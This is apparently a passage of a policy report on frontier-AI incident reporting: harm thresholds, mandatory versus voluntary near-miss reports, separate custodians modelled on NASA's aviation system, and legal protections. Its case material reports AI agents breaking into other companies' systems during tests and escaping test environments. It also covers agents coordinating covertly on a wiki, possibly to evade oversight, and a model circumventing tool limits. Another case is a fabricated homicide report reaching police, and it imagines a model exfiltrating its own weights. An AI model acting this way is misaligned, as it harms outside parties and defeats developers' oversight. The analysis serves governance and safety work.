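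That is a bigger weakness for AI than for nuclear power, where engineers have had decades to learn which malfunctions tend to precede a disaster. In 2025 hardly anyone would have thought to list "agents adopt a stranger's website as a message board". An AI list would therefore need an owner with the power to amend it quickly, and entries that describe events without requiring predictions. California's fourth category of critical safety incident describes an event, in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but also requires the episode to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. That condition gives the developer back much of the discretion that a list is supposed to remove.

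### A breach of a named safeguard

Under Ortega's own proposal, a developer would prepare a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system. This is a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat to national security. It consists of specific claims, each supported by evidence such as the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. After release, any event that weakens one of the claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

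Suppose a developer has claimed that its system cannot meaningfully help people without cyber expertise attack critical infrastructure. The developer then finds the system coaching such a person through an attack on an electrical substation. The claim is false, so the developer must report the incident, whether or not anyone lost power.

The argument for this definition runs as follows.

1. Nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens could each, in the worst case, kill thousands of people in a short time, and frontier AI may soon be comparable.
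2. Regulators in those fields define incidents by clear criteria, and they include precursors that harmed nobody.
3. The OECD's definition includes precursors but lacks clear criteria.
4. Checking an event against claims written beforehand provides both, because the developer did much of the deciding before anything went wrong. It also spares the agency a flood of false alarms, since most events weaken no claim.

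The fourth step is the most open to doubt. Ortega concedes that some events will remain hard to classify and sets no standard of evidence for when an event "weakens" a claim. The definition also gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible. To counter this, Ortega suggests that a government body review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. But the procedure is clear only when claims are specific. Whether one novice's use of a model to write malware weakens the claim of "no unacceptable cyber risk" is about as debatable as whether it could plausibly lead to serious harm.

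Developers whose safety cases make more claims would file more reports, so a thorough developer could report more often than a careless competitor. A regulator that ranked companies by their number of reports could therefore mistake the careless company for the safer one.

Ortega limits the proposal to systems already released to the public, but notes that a safety case could also cover internal use. Without that extension, the proposal would miss incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during testing.

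Measure 7.6 of the EU's Code of Practice already sets a mild version of this threshold, since a near miss can require a signatory to update its written case for a model. A legislature could build on that by requiring a report of the event itself and letting someone other than the company decide what counts as material.

### The 2026 incidents under existing law

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said the attack had come from agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, during an internal evaluation. Arnold and Llerena (2026) give these dates in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and argue that the episode shows a need for stronger duties to share information.

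California officials said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is unsurprising, because two of the law's four reportable events require a death or bodily injury, and a third requires a catastrophic risk to have materialized. The fourth, deception of the developer, comes closest, but it excludes tests designed to elicit deception and requires evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom had been wrong to veto his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047.

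In Europe, OpenAI did report the break-in to the AI Office, and Bastians and Herbosch argue that the AI Act required it to. The most likely basis is serious harm to property, since the agents compromised part of another company's infrastructure. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, describes an AI Office investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other companies, and reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such testing.

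The second incident came to light in September but dates from the spring. OpenAI's agents had written about 18,000 posts to a dormant German-language wiki, which they used to exchange messages. OpenAI confirmed the episode on September 5. Reuters had reported that the company's leadership had known for weeks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). Hennis checked the wiki against each harm in Article 3(49). Nobody died, no infrastructure failed, and no published account pointed to a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. Property damage was the only arguable harm, and unwanted posts on an abandoned site fall well short of serious damage. Hennis presents this as an inference from the text, not a regulator's ruling, but it seems right.

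Sources conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki anyway. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson's remarks about the wiki on September 7, in which the spokesperson said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, took this to mean a report about the wiki and suggested that a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad just after the company had promised to disclose more. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on September 18, says that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in but not the wiki. Both accounts could be right, since the spokesperson may have been referring to the Hugging Face report. So the wiki is weak evidence that companies report events they don't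 have to.

The Commission also confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used it for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' allegation. A clearer legal definition would not have settled how to classify this case, because the classification depends on what the agents did, and OpenAI presumably holds much of the evidence.

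Anthropic considers some of the year's incidents significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September, and describes their real-world impact as minimal. Its agents submitted 20 incomplete applications for nonimmigrant visas on a live US State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. Nobody had processed any of them when the company found out, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the practice environments meant for the agents had failed to load. Anthropic's tests also led to a fabricated homicide report reaching the authorities in Philadelphia. Anthropic says in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that it briefed the White House and notified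 each government agency involved.

That assessment seems fair for the visa forms, but the homicide report could easily have turned out worse, because police who believed it might have sent armed officers to someone's home.

| Event | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI reported it to the AI Office (official); the Act probably required the report (inference) | Below the threshold (official) |
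| Posts on the German wiki | Probably below the threshold (inference); sources conflict on whether OpenAI reported it | Probably below the threshold (inference) |
| Alleged targeting of RubyGems | OpenAI filed no formal report (official); whether it had to depends on disputed facts | Probably below the threshold (inference) |
| Visa applications and false homicide report | Probably below the threshold (inference) | Below the threshold (inference) |

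The other thresholds would have sorted these events differently. A test of plausible harm would surely have covered the Hugging Face event and probably the homicide report. Whether it would have covered the wiki event is unclear, because the worry there was that agents were coordinating where their developer had not meant them to, and it is hard to say which listed harm that could have caused. A safeguard test would have covered most of the events if the developers had claimed in writing that agents under test could not act on outside systems.

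A list with an entry for agents that take unauthorized actions on other people's systems would also cover these events, because they all involve such actions. But an entry that broad would cover trivial behavior too. For example, one of the four kinds of behavior in Anthropic's account is its model Claude using URL-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages.

### The case for making near-miss reports mandatory

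*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organization GovAI, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Dixon and Frase had argued for mandatory near-miss reports in 2025, but GovAI could cite real cases from the summer of 2026.

GovAI's best evidence is that the public learned of these cases from independent researchers, the companies that agents had broken into, government evaluators, and AI developers that chose to disclose them. Fischer and Presta (2026) likewise write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report. If Reuters had not learned of the wiki, OpenAI might have disclosed it much later or not at all.

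This is good evidence that voluntary public disclosure is unreliable. It is weaker evidence against a confidential near-miss channel, because AI developers had no such channel to use. Once OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki, its practical choices were to disclose it publicly, to tell a regulator that could fine the company or soon would be able to, or to say nothing. A confidential channel without penalties might have received a report weeks before the story became public, but the experience of the railroads suggests that many companies would not have joined.

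The recommendation to cover training and evaluation is easier to accept. Developers now give agents tools, computers and sometimes internet access long before selling them, so a model with no users can still harm outsiders. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were under evaluation, and one of the models behind them was unreleased. Harm-based laws seem designed for finished products that customers already use, but there is little reason for the reporting duty to depend on whether the model was on sale.

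GovAI also wants the law to specify what data developers must preserve, and it wants more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions to whoever runs it. Both would make mandatory reporting easier to enforce. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had attacked it, but five days passed between its disclosure and OpenAI's. If OpenAI had said nothing, an authority would have needed another way to trace the agents. Better records also help developers notice their own incidents, which a duty to report cannot do by itself. GovAI adds that the EU does not require independent investigations or routine sharing of lessons between developers, so the rest of the industry may learn nothing from a report to the AI Office.

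The White House has apparently gone further than GovAI, at least in words. According to Cross, a federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force responded to the visa applications by demanding that AI companies immediately disclose unauthorized agent behavior, and called disclosure "not optional". Read literally, the demand sets no minimum level of harm or risk, so it would cover the URL shorteners if Anthropic had not authorized them.

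### The case for keeping near-miss reports voluntary

The Frontier Model Forum and the Institute of Medicine's committee both preferred voluntary reporting for near misses. A proposal in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would also leave reporting of near misses and operational failures voluntary, but would require reports of deaths, disruptions of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. The arguments for voluntary reporting concern candor, volume and vagueness, and some are stronger than others.

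A company can meet a legal duty to report without giving much useful information. Under SB 53, a company can submit a short, plain description of a critical safety incident. If it also had to report near misses, it could describe them just as briefly, without explaining why they happened. Its lawyers would have reason to recommend this. OpenAI itself disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, and California sued the company over it in November, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

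Candor matters somewhat less in reports about AI agents than in reports from pilots. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway may be the only person who can explain why. An agent's developer can keep a record of its commands and often of its written reasoning, and an inspector can demand that record. But the logs leave out human factors, such as why the team believed that the test environment was sealed, or whether someone had raised doubts and lost the argument. Staff will volunteer that information only if they feel safe, and it may be the most useful part of the report for other companies.

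The objection that mandatory reporting would produce too many reports depends almost entirely on the threshold. If AI had close to the 300 near misses per harmful event that Wei and Heim cite as an upper estimate, a duty to report them all could overwhelm a small office. California's Office of Emergency Services would have to separate reports of agents that used URL shorteners from reports of agents that broke into companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years, and says the state must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. But the governor's office puts the number of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited outside platforms in the dozens,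 and an office could read that many reports.

Vagueness is the strongest objection to a general duty. Ortega's criticism of "could plausibly lead to" applies equally to the Code of Practice's definition of a near miss, which depends on what "could have" happened. If a fine depends on such a phrase, some companies will report everything to be safe, and others will pay for a legal opinion that nothing reportable occurred. Wei and Heim found no consensus definition even of an AI "incident" as of July 2025, and in September 2026 OpenAI said the industry still had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning model behavior that departs from what its developer intended. OpenAI has since announced an internal framework for faster reporting, according to Euractiv, but one company's internal standard does not help a regulator compare companies.

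There is a good case against requiring developers to report every near miss. The case against requiring them to report a few well-described kinds is much weaker. A short list limits the number of reports and removes most of the vagueness about what to report, which leaves only the worry that developers will be less candid when reporting is mandatory.

### A middle tier of mandatory but protected reports

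A legislature could meet that worry by requiring companies to report the most serious near misses while giving those reports much of the protection that voluntary reports receive. The EU's aviation rules already combine mandatory reporting with non-punitive treatment. GovAI's brief similarly proposes requiring near-miss reports and piloting safe harbors for companies that report early and candidly. The Code of Practice takes a small step in this direction. Hennis notes its recital that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", although this does not stop an authority from acting on what a report contains.

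The middle tier should probably use a list of incident types. A sensible first entry would be an agent entering another organization's systems without permission. The Hugging Face incident fits, and the RubyGems incident might, depending on whether the researchers are right. The visa form incident doesn't fit, since anyone can fill in a public web form, and Anthropic could have reported it to the voluntary channel. A second entry might be a model evading its developer's monitoring outside a test designed to provoke this. That would extend California's clause to cases where nobody has shown an increase in catastrophic risk. The wiki incident might qualify if the agents were posting there to avoid oversight and not just for convenience.

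Starting with break-ins at other organizations would also make mandatory near-miss reporting easier to enforce, because the victim has logs too. Hugging Face detected the intruder in its own systems, and outside researchers raised the alarm about RubyGems. The usual objection to mandatory near-miss reporting is that an authority cannot catch a company that stays silent. That is more of a problem when an agent misbehaves entirely inside the developer's own network, where enforcement would depend on preserved logs and on inspectors with the right to read them.

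The middle tier creates a second line to argue about, and companies would have an incentive to describe serious incidents as near misses to get the protection. The law could remove much of that incentive by withdrawing the protection if serious harm later comes to light, but then companies would hesitate to rely on it. Staff might also become more careful about what they send to the voluntary channel, for fear of revealing an event their employer had a duty to report.

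Incidents that cause real but limited harm are harder to classify. OpenAI may have seen the break-in at Hugging Face as a warning of something worse, but for Hugging Face the harm had already happened. Protecting the developer's report could look like sparing the developer at the victim's expense, so a legislature might reasonably decide that any incident that does actual damage to an outsider belongs in the ordinary mandatory channel. The middle tier would then cover only cases in which an agent gained access to a system or evaded its monitoring without doing damage.

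On balance, a short mandatory list with some protection looks better than a general duty or a purely voluntary system, though the evidence is mostly by analogy. Nuclear operators report precursors under a list, but their regulator inspects their plants and understands them well. It will take time to build an AI regulator that can do the same.

### Proposals to amend SB 53

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models while they are still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

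OpenAI's definition of a serious incident covers only conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Because of the word "could", the definition includes some near misses, so OpenAI has accepted at least part of the case for requiring attention to them. But the definition fits the Hugging Face break-in, which was already widely known, much better than the other incidents of 2026. Posting on an open wiki or submitting a visa form bypasses no security control. An agent that tampered with its own developer's systems would also fall outside the definition, which mentions only third parties.

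Even so, the request shows how much the debate had changed in a few months. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) links the request directly to what the company's models had done in July. When a developer says the law should cover its own near-catastrophes in testing, it is harder for others to argue that only released products matter.

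California's government published broader recommendations on November 18, after Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) calls for expanded safety incident reporting, independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, and state power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. It does not define the new reporting threshold or mention a separate channel for near misses, so the legislature is left to decide whether "expanded" means more kinds of harm, a list of events, or near misses in general.

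If California amends its definition and New York does not amend its similar one, the same break-in could be reportable in one state and not in the other. California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

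## Choosing who holds each kind of report

Reports of serious harm should go to an authority that can act on them. Near-miss reports are harder to place because people often fear reporting to the bodies best able to fix the problem. One solution is custodian separation, which gives near-miss reports to a body that has no power to punish whoever sends them. The best-known example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976.

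### Why the FAA handed collection to NASA

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew descended too early while approaching Washington's Dulles airport and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told their company, but according to NASA (2021) there was no way to share the information with other airlines. That December, a TWA crew descended too early on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

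The FAA started its own reporting program in May 1975 and handed it to NASA within a year. In *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, the FAA acknowledges that its enforcement role would have discouraged people from reporting. NASA had researchers who studied human error in aviation, and it had no power to suspend licenses. NASA manages the system and handles the reports independently, but the FAA still funds it and offers reporters limited immunity from penalties.

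### How NASA handles a report

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others can file reports with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and more than 99% of them now arrive electronically. The *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to the reports after they arrive.

1. NASA stamps the report with the date and time. Two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read it within five working days and decide how much more work it needs.
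2. If the report describes a hazard that somebody should deal with, the analysts can send an alert, without names, to an organization with the authority to fix it.
3. The analysts combine reports of the same event into one record. They choose some records for full analysis and code these using a standard set of categories.
4. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up anything the report left unclear.
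5. NASA removes everything that could identify the reporter. The name and address are on a strip at the top of the form, which NASA sends back to the reporter as proof of filing.
6. After a final check, the record enters a public database, and NASA destroys the original report in both paper and electronic form.

The telephone call is possible only because the system is confidential rather than anonymous. NASA keeps the reporter's name long enough to ask questions, then gets rid of it. After that, nobody can obtain the name from NASA or go back to the reporter with new questions. An AI custodian could copy this procedure without losing the technical evidence, as long as the developer kept its own logs.

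NASA issues alert bulletins about urgent hazards and notices about less urgent ones, and discusses some of both with the FAA in a monthly teleconference. It also analyzes its records for government agencies on request, sometimes within two days, and publishes a newsletter, *CALLBACK*, which typically gets more than 1.5 million reads a year. It withholds the names of people and companies and any other identifying details. The system does not cover accidents or crimes, so a pilot cannot use it to keep a crash confidential.

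One 2023 notice concerned confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles International Airport. The airport replied that the area met the standards, but it would repaint and enlarge the "X" on the closed pavement and move it closer to the runway.

### How far the aviation record supports separation

NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing with the White House budget office, estimates about 126,000 ASRS reports a year, up from some 400 a month when the system began. Processing them costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report. The cost is low partly because most reports get only a quick reading. In an older InvestigateWest article, the system's director said that NASA fully processed only 20% of reports and had received no increase in funding since 1997. By the end of 2023, NASA had received just over two million reports and sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280.

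These volumes are weaker evidence than they look that pilots trust NASA more than their regulator, though people often cite them for that. About 107,000 of the 126,000 reports reach NASA through airlines, which collect them on their own forms and forward selected information. Many of the people who wrote those reports had already told their employer. Some had in effect told the FAA too, because it sits on the committees that review reports in a type of airline program it began testing in 1997. Only about 19,000 reports a year go straight to NASA. That is still a lot of people choosing to write to NASA, but most of the growth may be due more to the airlines' programs than to keeping the custodian separate from the regulator.

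The railroad version of the system is a further reason for caution, because NASA expected only about 4,000 reports a year from it despite similar protections. NASA puts the cost of each program at about $3 million, so a railroad report costs some 30 times as much as an aviation report. Wei and Heim note that few railroads joined, and that some of those later left because they thought the program was ineffective. Wei and Heim attribute the aviation system's success partly to the FAA involving the industry early in the design.

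### Recipients in nine industries

Wei and Heim compared US reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Reports that companies must make by law usually go to a regulator. When a non-regulatory agency receives the reports, the system is generally non-punitive and aims at learning, since an agency without regulatory authority can do little to hold anyone accountable.

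Wei and Heim give another reason, besides reporters' trust, to prefer that a non-regulator hold reports meant for learning. A regulator may not want to hear about problems that make it look bad, such as a fault in a product it approved. This reason gets less attention, but it could matter for AI if governments begin approving models before release.

Regulators are better suited to handling complaints from the public. Wei and Heim cite evidence that letting the public and product users report to a regulator improves product safety, especially if the regulator can act on what it learns. They also describe the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but has no regulatory authority. It lets outside parties take part, and companies have an incentive to cooperate because they get to see the evidence.

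Many of the systems that Wei and Heim reviewed, however, use the same channel for near misses and harmful events. Their review shows which arrangements are common, but we can't infer from it how many reports the FAA would have received if it had kept running the reporting program itself. Wei and Heim are unsure that the aviation model suits AI, partly because AI developers compete more fiercely over technical information than airlines do.

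### Candidate custodians for AI

A government that wanted a separate custodian for AI near-miss reports could choose a walled-off unit of the regulator, a standards or safety institute, an industry body or an independent nonprofit.

A walled-off unit would sit inside the regulator but could not share reporters' names with enforcement staff. It would be quick to set up and could use the regulator's experts and secure systems. However, a new director could change the internal rule that separates the unit from enforcement, and staff might move between the two. The FAA's decision in 1976 also counts against this option. But Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary programs that the FAA now maintains itself, so a regulator can apparently earn enough trust over several decades, which a new AI regulator would not have had.

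A standards or safety institute tests models or writes technical guidance, but cannot fine anyone. The American candidate is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Such an institute already needs staff who understand frontier models, and as part of the government it can get help with security. Its budget and priorities can change with each administration. It may also depend on developers' goodwill for access to their models, which gives it a reason not to embarrass them. If it tests models before release, a developer might worry that a candid near-miss report would lead to tougher testing later.

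The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious industry body to hold reports. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes another kind, a mutual insurer that would enforce standards, pool safety research and have frontier companies review one another's incidents. Engineers from these companies understand the technology better than almost anyone, and membership fees could provide steady funding. But the companies funding the body would also be the subject of its reports. Developers would have to show their failures to competitors, and Wei and Heim list antitrust law among the issues policymakers would have to clarify.

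An insurer is an awkward custodian because it can punish members by raising their premiums, so they might fear it almost as much as a regulator. But an insurer also loses money when members repeat each other's mistakes, which gives it a stronger motive than most custodians have to find out what went wrong.

Independent nonprofits already run the best-known public databases of AI incidents. Wei and Heim find that these databases lack support from companies and often lack the details needed to learn from incidents. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. Nonprofits can do better when an industry cooperates. A US database of dam incidents draws on federal programs, engineers and professional organizations, and a charity runs Britain's counterpart to ASRS. In AI, Fischer and Presta note that OpenAI allowed a third-party investigation of the Hugging Face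 break-in, which the nonprofit METR carried out. But OpenAI could have refused, and a nonprofit that depends on a company's permission has to consider whether it will get permission again.

Security matters more for AI incident reports than it did for aviation reports. A pilot's account of a missed radio call is of little use to a criminal, but an account of how an AI agent escaped its test environment could include working instructions for breaking into other systems. A collection of such accounts would be well worth stealing, and a small nonprofit would struggle to protect it from a foreign intelligence service.

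| Custodian | Enforcement power | Expertise | Security | Funding | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walled-off unit of the regulator | Held by colleagues | Shared with the regulator | Good | Regulator's budget | Moderate; may also avoid news that embarrasses the regulator |
| Standards or safety institute | None | Good if it tests models | Good | Public, but exposed to politics | Moderate; may need developers' cooperation |
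| Industry body | None in law; an insurer could raise premiums | Best | Varies; competitors may see reports | Steady, from members | High |
| Independent nonprofit | None | Varies | Weakest | Donations or grants | Depends on donors and on access |

A safety institute looks like the best place to hold near-miss reports, mainly because it is the only candidate that combines expertise and good security with no power to punish. The case would be stronger if a legislature fixed the institute's funding for several years and assigned model testing to different staff. An industry body could still circulate technical warnings quickly among its members, as similar bodies do in cybersecurity.

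The Federation of American Scientists and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, have each proposed a federal hub for AI incident reports. A single hub would reduce fragmentation. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 federal requirements to report cybersecurity incidents, some of them duplicative, across 22 agencies. They contrast this with the Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of everything from oil spills to railroad accidents and sends each to the right agency. But a hub that forwarded every near miss to a regulator would not keep the two tiers separate. A company would also want to know who could read its report while the hub was deciding where to send it.

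### Present arrangements in California, Brussels and Washington

California's Office of Emergency Services receives both incident reports and developers' confidential risk summaries, so it should be able to compare what a developer expected with what happened. The attorney general handles penalties, which partly separates receiving reports from enforcing the law. This may not reassure companies much, since both offices belong to the state that sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in.

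The office is also a disaster agency, and it must compete with better-funded employers for AI expertise. One contributor to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* has since joined the office, but another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.

In the EU, the AI Office both receives reports and enforces the law. According to Fischer and Presta, it judged OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in insufficient. An investigation followed, but it may have been only a preliminary inquiry, because Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The incidents were already public, so the Commission might have investigated even without a report. A regulator should investigate reports of serious harm, but a developer that has seen OpenAI investigated after filing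 a report is unlikely to send the same office a candid account of a near miss.

The White House is designing a federal disclosure process. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force held its first formal meeting on October 15 and put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of working out how AI labs should tell federal officials about breaches, hacks and other incidents. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force also adopted its charter then, starting a 120-day period for its work that ends in February 2027.

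The day after that meeting, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for developers. It defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise their operator's controls, whether or not this affects anyone outside. A "control near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. If an agent escapes from a test environment and harms nobody, the escape is therefore an incident under the federal definition, but it would be a near miss under a definition based on harm.

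Hoefer describes channels for sharing information about both kinds of event with the three agencies. None of the agencies regulates AI developers, so this is formally closer to custodian separation than anything in California or the EU. Whether it works that way depends on the process Michael designs. If every report to NIST also goes to the task force, developers will judge the channel by how the task force behaves. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force told developers in October that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Putting a defense official in charge may also worry companies that hope to sell AI to the military, since they could fear losing a contract more than paying a fine.

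The task force may since have softened its approach. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says that in November the task force urged agencies to limit liability for companies that report voluntarily. This is a weak source because it is a post on a software vendor's blog.

### Who may file

In the aviation system, every report comes from an individual, even when an airline forwards it. An AI channel meant to receive reports from individuals has to address different fears.

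Pilots may fear losing their licenses, but AI engineers don't have licenses, and a regulator would normally fine the company. An engineer who reports a near miss therefore probably worries most about the employer. This makes a custodian's independence from AI companies more important than its independence from the regulator, so an industry body is a poor choice to hold engineers' reports. Engineers also lack the union support that aviation workers have. Labor unions help run some of the FAA's voluntary programs, but Wei and Heim describe unions as virtually non-existent in the AI industry.

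Outside researchers and testers can report events that a developer has missed or would rather not discuss. According to Fischer and Presta, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside lab, and Google told the public nearly two months later, only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. If the lab had been able to file with a custodian, other developers might have heard sooner. The NIST, NSA and CISA guidance tells developers to set up channels for reports from affected outsiders. These channels are useful, but the developer still decides what to do with the information.

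Developers are not in a position to report some incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* for independent reporting that also covers open models and AI agents. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The company that released such a model may have no record of what it did on someone else's computer, so the owner of the infected machine or a researcher studying the worm would have to file the report.

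Victims may also have information that developers lack, and both victims and the developers that want to warn them need to be able to find the right office. When OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. If there had been a custodian with a published address and someone on duty, the message would have reached somebody who understood it, though OpenAI would not have written any earlier. The White House task force has also considered reports from victims. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) describes talks in November about getting critical sectors to report attacks that use AI, a month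 before the US law behind cyber information-sharing was due to expire.

Ordinary users are the least likely to contact a government. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government agency. A custodian that wants to hear from users will therefore need companies to pass on the more serious complaints. China already requires AI providers to create channels for user reports.

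Letting more people file brings in information that would otherwise be missing. In one study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added details to another 7% from other sources. Wider filing also brings in complaints about rude chatbots and wrong answers, which somebody has to sort. It probably makes sense to let staff, researchers and victims file directly with the custodian, and to have companies screen users' reports first. Even then, the parties may disagree about who is responsible for reporting what. NIST held a workshop on incident management with more than 400 participants in May 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

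### The case against separation

A custodian without authority can warn people but cannot make them act. NASA's *Program Outputs* acknowledges that ASRS has no direct operational authority and works through the cooperation of others. At Los Angeles the airport cooperated. In other cases nobody acts on the information, as with the near-miss data that went unused before the midair collision near Washington in January 2025. GovAI wants developers to plan how they will fix the failures behind an incident and wants somebody to check that they have done it, but a custodian with no power over developers could not insist on either.

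Separating the two bodies also splits the evidence between them. Suppose the regulator has two reports of agents damaging hospital networks, and the custodian has forty reports of agents reaching them and stopping. Each body sees only part of a pattern that would be obvious to anyone with all 42 reports. The custodian can share its reports without names, but the regulator may not know to ask for them. Both bodies would also have to recruit from the same small group of experts. NASA's analysts have more than 600 years of combined aviation experience, and AI has no comparable supply of veterans.

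The hardest case is a report of continuing danger. An engineer might tell the custodian in confidence that a model has copied its own weights to an outside server and is still running there. A general warning with the names removed would be little use, because someone has to find that server and shut it down. Keeping the secret would protect the reporter but leave the public in danger, while breaking the promise of confidentiality would probably lead to fewer reports afterward. The only good solution is for the custodian to announce an exception for continuing danger before it receives any reports, and to accept that this will discourage some people from reporting.

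A legislature could reduce the other drawbacks by having the custodian keep the names and send the lesson to the regulator within a few days. The regulator would then have to say publicly, by a fixed date, what it had done in response. This would not force the regulator to act, but it would make it harder to ignore a warning without anyone noticing. The arrangement works best for faults that many developers share, because if only one company has the fault, the regulator needs to know which one.

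Much therefore depends on what the mandatory channel covers. If developers must tell an authority that can act about break-ins at other organizations and attempts to evade monitoring, the custodian will mostly receive reports of less dangerous events, and it is reasonable to give up some power to act on those in order to hear about them. If the mandatory channel covers only deaths and disasters, the custodian will hold some of the industry's most urgent warnings and can only pass them on.

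## Protecting reports from disclosure and from use in enforcement

A court can order a custodian to hand over a report it promised to keep secret, unless a statute protects the report. A regulator's promise of leniency does not bind other regulators, private plaintiffs or the regulator's own next director. A legislature that wants candid reports therefore has to write the protection into law, and it can choose among four kinds of protection that people often confuse.

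### Four kinds of protection

Suppose the maker of the self-driving car that ran a stop sign at an empty junction files a near-miss report. An engineer writes in the report that the team had seen the fault in testing and released the software anyway.

A public-records exemption stops a journalist or competitor from getting the report through a freedom-of-information request, but it doesn't stop people from getting it in other ways. If a similar car hits a cyclist a month later, the cyclist can sue and demand the company's own copy in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents.

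A privilege blocks that demand, so the cyclist's lawyers cannot obtain the report or show it to a jury. They can still get the car's logs, and they can question the engineer under oath about what the team knew. The US Supreme Court made the same distinction for conversations between lawyers and clients in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), holding that the privilege covers the communication but not the facts communicated.

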